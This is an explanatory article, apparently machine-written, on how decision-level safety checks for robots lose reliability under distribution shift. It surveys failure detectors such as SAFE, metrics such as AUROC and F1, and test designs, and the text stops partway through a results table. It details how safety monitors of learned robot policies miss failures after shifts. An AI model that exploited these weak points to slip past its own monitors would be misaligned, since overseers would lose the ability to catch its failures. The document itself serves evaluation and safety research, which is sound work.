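# How decision-level safety checks for robots lose reliability when deployment differs from training

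## What a robot's decision-level safety check does and what changes at deployment

A decision-level safety check is the part of a robot's software that judges whether a plan, command or ongoing behaviour is acceptable in its context, and that can block, replace or question it. Engineers add these checks because many robots now get their actions from learned programs, whose behaviour nobody can list in advance. The checks are mostly learned programs too, or they rely on numbers estimated from recorded data. The recordings come from particular rooms, tasks, cameras and robots, and deployment involves different ones. The check may then become less reliable, and the loss is easy to overlook because the check still returns answers in the same format.

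A household robot is about to water a plant on a windowsill, and a power strip lies directly below the plant. A safety check must answer yes or no to this step, and the right answer is no because water may run onto the strip. If the next step were to move the power strip away, the right answer would be yes, even with every object in the same place. Watering would also be fine if the strip were not there. *EMBGuard* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) uses variants like these to train and test an image-based check. The danger depends on both the scene and the action, so a list of dangerous objects or of dangerous actions would not be enough.

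### Three kinds of safety

In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) divide the safety of robots that use foundation models into three kinds. Foundation models are large networks pretrained on broad data and then adapted to many uses. Action safety means the robot's movements stay within physical limits, so that it avoids collisions, excessive force and moving its joints past their range. Decision safety means the robot's behaviour suits the situation, given what people generally know about the world. One of the paper's examples is that a soft toy must not go on a hot stove. Human-centred safety means the people around the robot find it predictable, understandable and trustworthy over time. A robot could water the right plant at the right time without bumping into anything, and still fail on human-centred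 safety if it startles its owner every morning.

An action-level filter, which keeps motor commands within physical limits, cannot determine whether it is safe to water a plant, because its inputs are quantities such as joint angles, speeds and distances to obstacles. Watering a plant above a power strip can involve the same arm movement as watering one above bare floor. The filter then returns the same answer both times, and one answer is wrong. Somebody could add a rule against pouring near power strips, but they would have to think of power strips beforehand, and another component would have to find the strip in the camera image and recognise pouring. With those additions, the robot would have a narrow decision-level check.

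Decision-level safety also depends on action-level safety, because a model that reasons about scenes is usually too slow to stop an arm centimetres from a wall. Kim and colleagues therefore call for both a "decision gate" that screens plans and an "action gate" that constrains motor commands. They also assign human-centred violations to the decision gate, so the design separates the second and third kinds of safety less clearly than the definitions do.

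### From input to intervention

In the design that Kim and colleagues propose, a monitoring layer produces risk signals and an intervention layer acts when a signal passes a threshold. Most decision-level checks fit that pattern, in four steps:

1. The check takes an input. For the plant this is a camera image and the proposed action; elsewhere it is a written plan, a stream of motor commands, or numbers from inside the policy, the learned program that turns what the robot senses into actions.
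2. It turns the input into a score for how risky the situation is, or how likely the robot is to fail.
3. It compares the score with a threshold, the value above which it raises an alarm or intervenes.
4. Above the threshold it intervenes: it stops the robot, substitutes another action, sends the planner back to make a new plan, or puts a question to the user.

Each step can fail separately. Suppose the check intervenes when a score exceeds 0.7, and in daylight it scores watering above the strip at 0.9 and watering above bare floor at 0.2. In a dim room, the scores might fall to 0.6 and 0.1. The dangerous case still scores higher than the harmless one, but the check no longer intervenes. A lower threshold would fix this. If both scores were 0.4 instead, no threshold could separate the two cases. Ranking metrics such as AUROC detect only the second problem.

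The check's input depends on how the robot is built. In some robots, a language model lists the steps of a task, and a check can evaluate each step before the robot carries it out. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions directly, without producing a plan in between. Kim and colleagues concede that their decision gate has nothing to screen in a VLA. The action gate becomes the main safeguard, with limited help from a measure of how widely the policy spreads its predictions over possible actions. Other checks for VLAs update a score throughout a rollout, which is one complete attempt at a task.

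The main families of safety check differ mostly in where the score comes from. Failure detectors output a running score for how likely the current rollout is to fail, often computed from the policy's internal activations. World-model filters use a learned model to predict an action's outcome, and intervene if it looks unsafe. Vision-language judges are models that take images and text as input and classify whether a scene, plan or action is hazardous. Any of these scores can be combined with a calibrated alarm threshold, which a statistical procedure sets from held-out data to bound a chosen error rate.

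*Learning for Robot Decision Making under Distribution Shift* (Paudel, 2022) describes a simpler monitor, in which a vehicle records how well it detected pedestrians at each location. When it returns to a location, it uses that record to decide whether to drive itself or hand over to a human. An extension applies the record to new places that look similar, which assumes that the vehicle detects pedestrians about equally well in places that look alike.

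The fourth step also has drawbacks. Kim and colleagues imagine a robot carrying a hot pan across a kitchen as a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would stop the robot mid-motion, still holding the pan. They propose that the robot keep going but leave more clearance, for example 1.0 metre instead of the 0.3 metres needed just to avoid a collision, and refuse only if it cannot keep that distance.

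### What changes between training and use

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions on which engineers trained or calibrated a component and those in which the robot uses it. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, put this in the usual notation of machine learning. Training examples are pairs of an input $x$ and a correct answer $y$ from a distribution $P_{\text{train}}$, and examples in use come from another distribution, $P_{\text{test}}$. For the plant check, $x$ is the image with the proposed action, and $y$ is "hazardous" or "acceptable". Three cases then come apart:

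- In covariate shift the inputs change while the correct answer for any given input stays the same. The kitchen is darker, and water on a power strip is as dangerous as ever.
- In label shift the proportions of the answers change. The new owner keeps every plant above a socket, so many more of the robot's proposals are hazardous.
- In concept shift the same input calls for a different answer. The pump in the watering can has worn, and a command that used to pour a little water now floods the pot, though the image and the command are what they always were.

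The last case is hard to catch for any check that relies on noticing unfamiliar inputs, because the input is familiar. Sinha and colleagues say that methods for detecting anomalies and estimating a model's uncertainty generally apply only to covariate shift.

People describe shifts by what has changed in the robot or its surroundings. As an example of changed scene and lighting, Sinha and colleagues describe a delivery drone that flies at night with a vision model trained on daytime images. Pots, pans and clothes also vary between households, so every new home is a shift for a robot arm. Paudel separates such visual differences from structural ones in the environment, and adds the "reality gap" between the simulators where many robots learn and the world where they work.

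The wording of an instruction can change while the task stays the same. "Give the fern a drink" means the same as "water the plant", but a check that reads the instruction receives a different string.

Tasks also change at deployment, sometimes only in how often each one is needed. Sinha and colleagues describe engineers who train a home robot for the best average performance across ten chores, and so accept worse sweeping in exchange for better dishwasher loading. The robot then serves a user who mostly wants the floor swept poorly, even if its average in the lab was high.

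Dynamics, the way the robot and its surroundings respond to a command, drift as actuators wear. When the sensors lag, the check scores a scene that has already changed. For example, somebody slid the power strip under the plant half a second ago, but the latest image still shows bare floor.

Finally, the policy may change. In another of Sinha and colleagues' examples, a drone flies slowly and cautiously while it gathers data on how others in its airspace behave. It then flies aggressively using a model built from that data, and this change in its behaviour leads to encounters that the model does not cover. A check that engineers tuned on rollouts of last month's policy has the same problem when developers install a new policy.

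### Shifts at the start and shifts in mid-task

The timing of a shift also matters. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark built on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, separates 22 static shifts, which are in place before the robot starts, from 20 runtime shifts, which arise during the task. Static shifts include changed objects, camera positions and instruction wording. Runtime shifts include a target that moves, a camera that fails, a temporary delay, and an instruction that is rephrased midway through the task.

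Its designers ran 17 policies on eight held-out tasks. Without any shift, the policies succeeded in 63.8% to 98.5% of attempts. Static shifts lowered their success rates by 25.1 to 41.8 percentage points, and runtime shifts by 16.7 to 32.5, with an average of 26.5. The effect of a change could depend heavily on when it happened. One policy, LingBot-VA, succeeded in 56.7% of attempts when the object's receptacle was in a new position from the start, but in 29.2% when the receptacle moved during the task. Camera changes showed the opposite pattern, with 6.3% success for a static change and 60.8% for a change during the task. Combining shifts could also lower success much further than either shift alone. Five policies each succeeded in 69.6% to 99.2% of attempts under either of two static shifts, one of which recoloured an object, but in only 9.2% to 12.9% under both together.

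These figures describe policies, not safety checks, and not every failed task is a hazard. But they show how many more failures a check may face after a shift. OpenVLA-OFT, one of the VLAs in the comparison, failed in 2.9% of attempts under normal conditions and in 35.4% under runtime shifts, about twelve times as often. A check that missed one failure in five under both conditions would let through about 0.6 failures per hundred attempts before the shift and about 7 after it, leaving the robot's owner much worse off even though the check's error rate had not changed.

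In the benchmark tests, some policies also repeated their usual grasp after the target object was gone, and followed nearly the same path when meaningless tokens replaced the instruction. A check that looked only for unusual movement would have little to detect in these cases.

A check that inspects the scene only once, before the robot moves, cannot detect shifts that occur at runtime. A check that runs throughout can in principle detect them, but its errors tend to cluster in time. Sinha and colleagues point out that a perception model usually learns from shuffled images of many trips, whereas a vehicle will probably meet only one kind of weather on any one trip. A check that misreads one foggy frame is likely to misread the next hundred, so averaging over frames helps less than it would if the errors were independent.

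*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests failure detection under shifts of this kind. It uses LIBERO-PRO, an earlier variant of the same tasks, to test detection with objects in new positions, with a different visual environment, and with objects of a different colour, texture or size.

### Why an unusual input need not be dangerous

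Sinha and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about checks that stop the robot whenever its input is very unfamiliar. Suppose a drone's vision network fails to detect a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed and a nearby tree. Missing the bird is less likely to cause a collision. How much an error matters depends on its effect on the robot's next decisions, which varies with distance, speed and whatever else the robot has to rely on.

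In the kitchen, a novelty score would stop the robot at a harmless plant pot whose colour never appears in the training data, but could let it continue at a power strip under an ordinary windowsill, which may be typical and still dangerous. Sinha and colleagues therefore prefer to speak of a model's domain of competence, the conditions in which its individual predictions deserve confidence. This domain differs from the training distribution, since a model can also do badly on rare inputs without any distribution shift. The model's own confidence is a doubtful guide to its domain of competence, because classifiers are often confidently wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

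Novelty is still useful as a warning, because it is evidence that the other scores may be wrong. A robot that declines to pick up an object unlike any it has handled may avoid damaging it. But a check based only on novelty will stop the robot for many harmless but unfamiliar things, and each needless stop gives the owner a reason to switch the check off.

### A general claim and the source behind it

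Kim and colleagues write that the performance of decision-level add-ons, in which they include world models, language-model judges and uncertainty estimates, "degrades significantly under distribution shift", which limits reliability in real use. They are arguing for an architecture and run no experiment to test this claim. Their only source for it is *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2025).

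He and colleagues propose a way to prove that a robot's or vehicle's overall risk of failure is below a chosen limit, rather than that it never fails. They write that a mismatch between training and testing data can make AI models in general perform poorly in real applications. They also write, citing other work, that differences between systems and environments often break the guarantees of formal methods. Both points are close to the claim that decision-level checks lose reliability at deployment, but neither passage reports a trial of such a check under two sets of conditions, and this source does not measure the loss either.

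Their mathematics does show where such a loss would enter. Let $f(s)$ be 1 if the system fails in scenario $s$ and 0 if it does not, let $p(s)$ be the true frequency of scenarios and $\hat{p}(s)$ the frequency that the testers assumed. The estimate of the failure rate is then off by

$$\int f(s)\,\bigl(p(s)-\hat{p}(s)\bigr)\,ds.$$

The same sum gives a check's error rate if $f$ marks the scenarios in which the check errs. If a check errs in 20% of dim kitchens and 1% of bright ones, its error rate is 2.9% on a test set where one kitchen in ten is dim, and 10.5% in homes where half are. We can calculate this increase only because the example supplies all the numbers. For a real robot, nobody knows $p(s)$ exactly, and He and colleagues acknowledge that there is little information about where the failures lie. They treat changes to the system's own algorithms as a separate source of error. A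 single update can change behaviour so much that they would repeat the whole verification after each one, and they know of no effective practical solution.

Kim and colleagues may well be right that these checks become less reliable when conditions change. Sinha and colleagues also think it is generally hard to keep confidence measures calibrated under shift. But neither paper gives a number to support "significantly", and a single number is unlikely to apply to a world model, a language-model judge and an uncertainty estimate. Measuring the change for any of them requires running the same check in familiar and changed conditions and counting its errors in both.

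## How a loss of reliability is measured

A check may make more errors after a shift for three reasons. The policy may fail more often, which gives the check more failures to miss. The check may have become worse at ranking, so that failures no longer reliably score above successes. Or all the scores may have moved up or down together, so that the old threshold now lets failures through or flags harmless rollouts. Choosing a new threshold fully fixes the problem only in the third case.

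The policy's failure rate can differ greatly between shifts. In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) ran OpenVLA, an openly released VLA, on simulated tabletop tasks under seven kinds of change, with 200 rollouts for each. The policy failed in 27.5% of rollouts when the object layout changed and in 77.5% when the camera view changed.

A detector can also become worse at ranking failed runs above successful ones. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) used recorded runs of four VLAs on real robot arms to measure how often a failed run had a higher peak score than a successful run of the same task. Their failure detector scored the failed run higher in 62% of pairs on the task it was trained on, but in only 53.6% after a switch to another task or policy version. Chance would give 50%. A new threshold cannot fix this because it does not change the order of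 the scores.

### A thousand rollouts before and after a shift

In an invented example, a robot makes 1,000 attempts at its tasks before a shift in conditions and 1,000 after it. Before the shift, 10% of attempts fail, and the safety check catches 90% of the failures and flags 5% of the successes. After the shift, 40% of attempts fail, and the check catches 70% of the failures and flags 30% of the successes.

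| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Failed rollouts | 100 | 400 |
| Failures caught | 90 | 280 |
| Failures missed | 10 | 120 |
| Successes flagged | 45 of 900 | 180 of 600 |
| Alarms that are correct | 67% | 61% |
| Unflagged rollouts that fail | 1.2% | 22% |

The check's precision, the share of its alarms that are right, falls only from 67% to 61%, so an owner who judged the check by precision would notice little change. But the check now misses twelve times as many failures, because there are four times as many failures and it misses three times as large a share of them.

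Precision barely moves because two large changes nearly cancel. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, write it out with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of rollouts that fail, TPR is the share of failures that the check catches, and FPR is the share of successes that it flags. Precision would have risen to 92% if only the policy had got worse, with $\pi$ going from 0.1 to 0.4, and would have dropped to 21% if only the check had got worse.

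In this example, misses and false alarms rose together, so the ranking must have deteriorated. A misplaced threshold alone cannot explain this, because lowering a threshold catches more failures but flags more successes, and raising it does the opposite. The threshold may also have been misplaced, but checking that would require the scores.

The best threshold can change even when the scores do not. Stopping the robot is worthwhile when the odds of failure, given the score, exceed the harm of a needless stop divided by the harm of a missed failure. Those odds equal the overall odds of failure multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the score. When the failure share goes from 10% to 40%, the overall odds rise sixfold, from 1:9 to 2:3, so a sixth of the evidence is enough to justify a stop. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) reports the same problem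 for image classifiers. Decision rules tuned on development data did not carry over when only the class proportions changed, although metrics that do not depend on those proportions, such as AUROC, stayed the same.

### What the common metrics leave out

The false-alarm rate is the share of successful rollouts that the check flags, and the miss rate is the share of failures that it does not flag. Neither depends on how often the policy fails, so they are useful for comparing a check across conditions. To estimate how many failures the check will miss, an owner also needs to know how often the policy fails. The two rates should be reported together, because a check that never raises an alarm has a false-alarm rate of zero but misses every failure. Balanced accuracy combines them by averaging the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged. In the invented example it falls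 from 92.5% to 70%, but the drop alone does not show which kind of error increased.

AUROC is the probability that a check scores a randomly chosen failure higher than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUROC measures ranking and doesn't depend on a threshold, so it can stay high even when the alarm works badly at the threshold it uses. In one test in *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unusual conditions, the detector with the best AUROC took about 272 steps to raise an alarm at its calibrated threshold.

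What an AUROC means also depends on what is ranked. Some papers rank whole rollouts and others rank single time steps, and *FailureSpot* (2026) reports the two separately. If a test pools several tasks, a score can get a high AUROC by identifying the tasks the robot usually fails, even if it doesn't separate good rollouts from bad ones within the same task. For this reason, Jadhav and colleagues compare rollouts only within a task.

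F1 combines precision with recall, the share of failures caught:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP} + \text{FP} + \text{FN}}$$

TP is the number of failures caught, FP the number of successes flagged, and FN the number of failures missed. F1 leaves out the successes that the check correctly does not flag, so it tends to rise when failures become more common. In the invented example, a check that flagged every rollout would have an F1 of 0.18 before the shift and 0.57 after it.

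The F1 of Zhu and colleagues' detector rises from 76% after 60 actions to 95% after 160, but its false-alarm rate also rises, from 12.5% to 52%. By 160 actions, most successful rollouts had ended, leaving 25 that would succeed and 649 that would fail, so a check that flagged every rollout still running would have had an F1 of 98%.

A false-alarm rate per rollout also ignores repeated alarms, so a successful rollout with ten alarms counts the same as one with a single alarm. The number of alarms per rollout is closer to what an operator experiences, but it does not show whether the alarms came in rollouts that were going to fail anyway. The rates also depend on whether earlier alarms count. At step 60, Zhu and colleagues' detector had a score above the threshold in 70.7% of rollouts that would fail and 12.5% of those that would succeed. Counting every rollout whose score had crossed the threshold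 by then raises the figures to 83.5% and 50.7%. The higher figures apply to a robot that stops for good at its first alarm.

### Whether the alarm comes in time

Most of these metrics count an alarm as a detection even if it comes after the failure, for example after the robot has dropped a glass. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore count a failure as detected early only if the alarm comes at or before the moment of failure, and they plot early detections against false alarms. The drawback is that this requires judging when the failure happened. They used Google's Gemini model to label that moment from video, as the point where the mistake that caused the failure becomes apparent or, if there is no such mistake, where a human operator would take over.

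Average warning time is easier to report but also easier to misread. *ReAP* (2026) averages it over detected failures only, and finds that one detector with a long average lead on OpenVLA caught a limited share of the failures. That detector may have caught the easy cases early and missed the rest. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) note in *VLA-FAIL* that a detector that always raises an alarm at step zero has no delay. Their measure plots detection time against precision and counts a missed failure as detected at the end of the rollout.

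Elapsed time can also make a detector look better than it is. In many tests, a rollout stops as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failing robot continues until time runs out. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a "detector" that only counts steps. On PushT, a block-pushing task, it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.971, compared with 0.712 for FIPER, a real failure detector. Every failed PushT rollout ran to the 38-step limit, so an alarm late in the rollout caught every failure and flagged few successes.

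To confirm the cause, Li and colleagues ran 816 new episodes with GR00T, NVIDIA's vision-language-action model, and changed only the rule for ending a rollout. The clock's balanced accuracy rose from 0.500 to 0.965.

One remedy is to compare only rollouts that are still running at a fixed step, so that a detector based on elapsed time alone would score them all the same. Measured this way, FIPER's balanced accuracy a quarter of the way through PushT was 0.533, barely above chance. Jadhav and colleagues instead ignore all scores after the step at which the shortest recorded run of each task ended.

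This matters because a shift can change how long rollouts last. If worn joints slow the robot down, successful rollouts take longer, and a detector that depends partly on elapsed time will flag more of them. The detector's measured accuracy may then fall even though it processes the camera images as well as before.

### Test designs

The most common way to test a check under shift is to hold back some tasks from training. *SAFE* (2025), which introduced a widely used failure detector for VLAs, trains the detector on seven of the ten tasks in LIBERO's long-task set and tests it on the other three. This can show whether the detector works on new tasks, but the result depends on how much those tasks differ from the training tasks.

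Podolinsky and colleagues make that distance explicit by holding back from training individual tasks, then unfamiliar combinations of familiar parts, then a whole skill such as pushing a button. In the skill test, a detector based on distances between activations had the best early-detection score on familiar tasks, 71.2 out of 100, but scored only 15.9 on the missing skill. A detector that assigned scores at random would get about 20 at most. Their own probe fell from 67.8 to 39.0, so anyone choosing between the two on familiar tasks alone would have picked the one that did worse on the missing skill.

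Choosing which rollouts to include can also fix the failure rate in advance. For its hardware tests, *SAFE* collected 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks. This is sensible for estimating misses and false alarms, but precision or F1 from such data would not apply to a robot that fails one time in ten. In simulation, the paper leaves out a task on which the policy succeeded 98% of the time, because there were too few failures to detect.

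Controlled image changes alter only the camera's output and leave the task the same, so any difference in the results comes from the change. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies this method to a vision system that helps aircraft land. It uses three measures from *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Sena Ferreira and colleagues, 2022). Safety gain is the hazard that the monitor removes, residual hazard is the hazard that remains, and availability cost is the useful operation lost to the monitor's interventions.

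The vision model made errors on about 20% of ordinary images. Three monitors together rejected about half of those errors, at an availability cost of about 0.3. Every type and severity of image corruption raised the hazard that would exist without a monitor, which is the sum of safety gain and residual hazard. After a shift, a monitor's safety gain can therefore increase simply because there are more errors to catch. These tests do not show how often such corruptions occur in service, or whether real fog affects the check as simulated fog does.

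To find out whether an old threshold still works, testers need separate data for training the check, setting the threshold and running the final test. If they set the threshold on data from the changed conditions, the test won't show any harm from keeping the old one. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) keeps the three sets separate. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* sets a conformal threshold on held-out rollouts under the original conditions, then applies it to shifted scenes.

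Replaying recorded runs takes less work than running new trials on hardware. Jadhav and colleagues fed the recorded observations from 434 real runs back through the policy that had produced each run, and recomputed the internal activations that their detector needs. They kept a task only if the replayed actions closely matched the recorded ones. Replay is a fair test of a check that only monitors the robot, because the check's scores would not have changed what the robot did.

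Replay can also hide how slow a detector is. Seligmann and colleagues scored several competing detectors on replays because those detectors were too slow to run live. On a real robot, the extra delay could disturb its movements.

A replay also ends the same way whatever the check does, so testers have to let the check intervene to learn whether its alarms prevent accidents. Engineers call this a closed-loop trial. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes simulator tests that play the same scenarios with and without the monitor. The run without the monitor shows whether the robot would have failed, which testers can't tell from a run the monitor interrupted. These paired runs are easy to produce in a simulator but much harder in a kitchen, where nobody can put everything back exactly as it was.

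### A probe under occlusion, jitter and colour shift

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, show that different measures of reliability can differ widely. They took a version of OpenVLA trained for LIBERO's ten long tasks and tested it on five of them, running 100 episodes per condition (20 per task). One condition used unaltered images. The others covered part of the image with a black rectangle (occlusion), moved the image about (camera jitter), or changed the strengths of its colours. The scene, the instruction and the physics stayed the same. The success rate fell from 57% with unaltered images to 17% under occlusion.

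Probes, small models that read a quantity from the activations of a larger one, were then trained on occluded episodes to recognise the steps shortly before a failure. Automatic rules, which nobody had checked by hand, set the time of failure as the first moment when the robot gripped the wrong object, dropped something or stopped making progress. If no rule applied, the end of the episode was used. The test was whether the probes gave higher scores to the last 15 steps before failure than to the other steps of the same failed episodes.

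The best probe had an AUROC of 0.972 at layer 16 of the network, 0.952 at layer 8 and 0.801 at layer 10. Mahato and Ren tested only these three of its 32 layers. A simple alternative, which measures how much the policy's actions vary when the image changes slightly, scored 0.496, about the same as guessing.

Without retraining, the layer-16 probe scored 0.689 on camera jitter. That is above chance, so the probe was probably responding to more than the black rectangle. It could still have been responding to poor image quality in general, or to how far the task had progressed.

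Under the colour shift, the policy did not fail in any of the 100 episodes, so AUROC is undefined. The result is odd because the same policy failed in 43 of 100 episodes with unaltered images, and Mahato and Ren do not explain the difference.

Despite its high AUROC, the layer-16 probe gave 3.32 warnings per clean episode, the fewest of any probe tested. The threshold was set so that 5% of the steps in clean episodes scored above it. A warning needed two such steps in a row and then lasted for three steps, during which the robot carried out a dummy action instead of the policy's. Warnings were active only 2.63% of the time, but these figures imply episodes of nearly 400 steps, long enough for a low rate per step to produce several interruptions.

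Many clean episodes fail, so some of the warnings may have been justified, and the 3.32 is therefore not a false-alarm rate. It also comes from the same episodes used to set the threshold, so it does not show how often the probe would give warnings in new episodes.

The interventions also worsened the probe's ranking. When warnings under occlusion triggered the dummy action, AUROC fell from 0.972 to 0.815, and the probe gave about ten warnings per episode. The dummy actions changed what happened next, so the probe was no longer scoring the rollouts the policy would have produced on its own.

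The most serious limitation is that Mahato and Ren trained and tested the probe with the same tasks, starting states and random seed. A test episode could nearly repeat a training episode, with the same objects in the same places. Putting different episodes in the two sets would not solve this, because a second run can recreate the first. The 0.972 result shows that the activations contain information about approaching failure in these episodes, but not that the probe would predict failure in a new one.

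The difference between 0.972 and 0.689 also does not measure how much reliability the probe loses when the shift changes. Part of the difference may come from the probe closely fitting the particular occluded episodes used in training. The jitter score may also be too high, because the jitter episodes began from the same starting states. There is no score on clean episodes for comparison. The fall from 57% to 17% is a before-and-after measurement of the policy, not the probe. An equivalent measurement for the probe would require testing it on new starting states under each condition, with a threshold set on other data.

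## Failure detectors that read the policy's internal activations

Before a VLA outputs an action, it turns the camera image and the instruction into long lists of numbers, called activations. A failure detector can use these with almost no extra computation, because the policy produces them anyway. The approach relies on activations changing when a task goes wrong, and changing in a similar way across tasks. If they do, a detector trained on some tasks should also work on others. *SAFE* tested this idea with a detector of the same name.

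### From activations to a running score

*SAFE* used three VLAs: OpenVLA, $\pi_0$ and $\pi_0$-FAST. OpenVLA and $\pi_0$-FAST generate actions token by token, as a language model generates text. $\pi_0$ starts from random noise and refines it into a movement over several steps. In all three, the detector reads the final layer, just before the policy converts its activations into tokens or movements. That layer holds several vectors at each decision, for example one per token. SAFE reduces them to a single vector by taking the first, the last, both together or the average, whichever works best on held-out rollouts of the training tasks.

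A plot of $\pi_0$-FAST's activations on LIBERO's long tasks suggested that this could work. Failing moments from different tasks fell in the same region, which the paper calls the "failure zone". One rollout entered the zone only after the robot dropped a pot. OpenVLA's failures formed small scattered clusters instead, because the robot tended to freeze or shake in one of many positions.

To train the detector, people run the policy many times and label each rollout as a success or a failure. Nobody has to mark the moment when things went wrong. One version, SAFE-MLP, uses a small two-layer network that gives each step an output between 0 and 1, and adds these outputs up:

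$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma\bigl(g(e_\tau)\bigr)$$

Here $e_\tau$ is the activation vector at step $\tau$, $g$ is the network, and $\sigma$ maps its output into the range from 0 to 1. Training pushes the total up at every step of a failed rollout and down at every step of a successful one. The total can never fall during a rollout, even if the robot recovers from a mistake. The other version, SAFE-LSTM, uses a network with a memory of earlier steps and outputs a new score between 0 and 1 at each step, so its score can fall.

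The detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a time-varying threshold, calibrated on successful rollouts using conformal prediction. It adds less than a millisecond to each decision and usually takes less than a minute to train. Most of the effort goes into collecting rollouts, including failed ones.

Labelling whole rollouts takes little work, but it mislabels some of the training data. If a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then misses the bowl, SAFE treats the successful grasp as part of a failure. Park, Li and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* and propose a looser training rule. The highest-scoring step of a failed rollout must score above the highest-scoring step of a successful one, and scores within a failed rollout must be higher on average after their sharpest rise than before it. With the other settings kept the same, this rule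 improved balanced accuracy over labelling every step by 19.4 percentage points on OpenVLA and 18.6 on $\pi_0$.

SAFE-MLP may be especially prone to this problem. Each step's output is included in every later total, so the training formula gives the most weight to the earliest steps, when many rollouts that later fail are still going well.

### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

*SAFE* reports AUROC on new rollouts of the training tasks and on tasks the detector was not trained on. It also reports results for a simpler detector, whose failure score rises as the current activations get further from stored activations of successful rollouts and closer to those of failed ones.

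| Policy and test | SAFE-MLP, familiar tasks | SAFE-MLP, new tasks | Distance, familiar tasks | Distance, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| $\pi_0$-FAST, LIBERO | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| $\pi_0$, LIBERO | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| $\pi_0$ reproduction, SimplerEnv | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| $\pi_0$-FAST, real Franka arm | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

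In simulation, SAFE-MLP's average score falls only from 0.81 to 0.78 on new tasks. On the real arm, SAFE-MLP falls from 0.87 to 0.64, losing more than half of its advantage over chance, and SAFE-LSTM falls from 0.77 to 0.59.

*SAFE* attributes the weak hardware results to the variety of the tasks, which included closing a door, pressing a button and unfolding a cloth. Failures at such different tasks may have little in common, and a plot of the activations showed no clear failure zone. Pooling the tasks could also account for some of the loss, because a detector that gives one new task higher scores than another can have a low pooled AUROC even if it ranks rollouts well within each task. A separate threshold for each task would remove that part of the loss, but setting it would require collecting rollouts of the new task first.

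Later tests by other teams gave mixed results. *Progress Probes P^2* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested SAFE with $\pi_{0.5}$, a successor of $\pi_0$, on six tasks from the simulated benchmark VLABench. The detector was trained on three tasks and tested on the other three, using all 20 possible splits. SAFE-MLP's AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.930 when it had trained on all the tasks to 0.896 on new ones.

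Park and colleagues also used $\pi_{0.5}$ on VLABench but measured balanced accuracy at calibrated thresholds. SAFE-MLP scored 0.79 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on new ones. This drop is larger than the drop in AUROC, possibly because the threshold no longer suited the new tasks. But the tests also differed in other ways, and SAFE-MLP was already weaker on familiar tasks in Park and colleagues' test.

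On a real xArm robot, Park and colleagues found that SAFE-MLP's balanced accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.80 on new cube-handling tasks but rose from 0.78 to 0.88 on new kitchen tasks. SAFE-LSTM's fell from 0.85 to 0.60 on the new kitchen tasks. A detector is unlikely to get better because a task is new, so the new kitchen tasks probably had failures that SAFE-MLP could recognise more easily. Comparing familiar and new tasks therefore mixes the effect of novelty with that of task difficulty. Testing every split, as Bhardwaj and colleagues did, largely removes this problem because each task is held out equally often.

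The detector that Park and colleagues trained with their own rule lost less performance on the xArm. Its score fell from 0.97 to 0.91 on the cube tasks and stayed at 0.97 on the kitchen tasks.

### SAFE in changed scenes on a real robot

Deployment can differ from training in more than the task. Rajaprakash and colleagues developed a failure detector under source conditions and tested it under deployment conditions with changes in objects, clutter, lighting, the robot's starting position and the wording of instructions.

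The hardware tests used a Franka arm in the set-up of DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations. The source tasks were simple, such as putting a cube in a bowl, and the deployment rollouts added new objects and tasks, clutter, different lighting and new starting positions. The available version of $\pi_0$ never succeeded in preliminary trials, so it was fine-tuned on 20 demonstrations. $\pi_0$-FAST needed no fine-tuning. In simulation, the source was LIBERO-Spatial, whose tasks involve moving a bowl onto a plate, and the test was LIBERO-Plus, which perturbs LIBERO's tasks in many ways.

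The table shows F1 scores under deployment conditions, each averaged over nine alarm settings. These settings nominally allow false alarms in 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of successful rollouts. The last three rows show versions of SAFECAST, the remedy Rajaprakash and colleagues propose, which adds deliberately varied rollouts to the training data, the calibration data or both.

| Detector | $\pi_0$, simulation | OpenVLA, simulation | $\pi_0$, real robot | $\pi_0$-FAST, real robot |
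|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict failure | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Varied training only | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Varied calibration only | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

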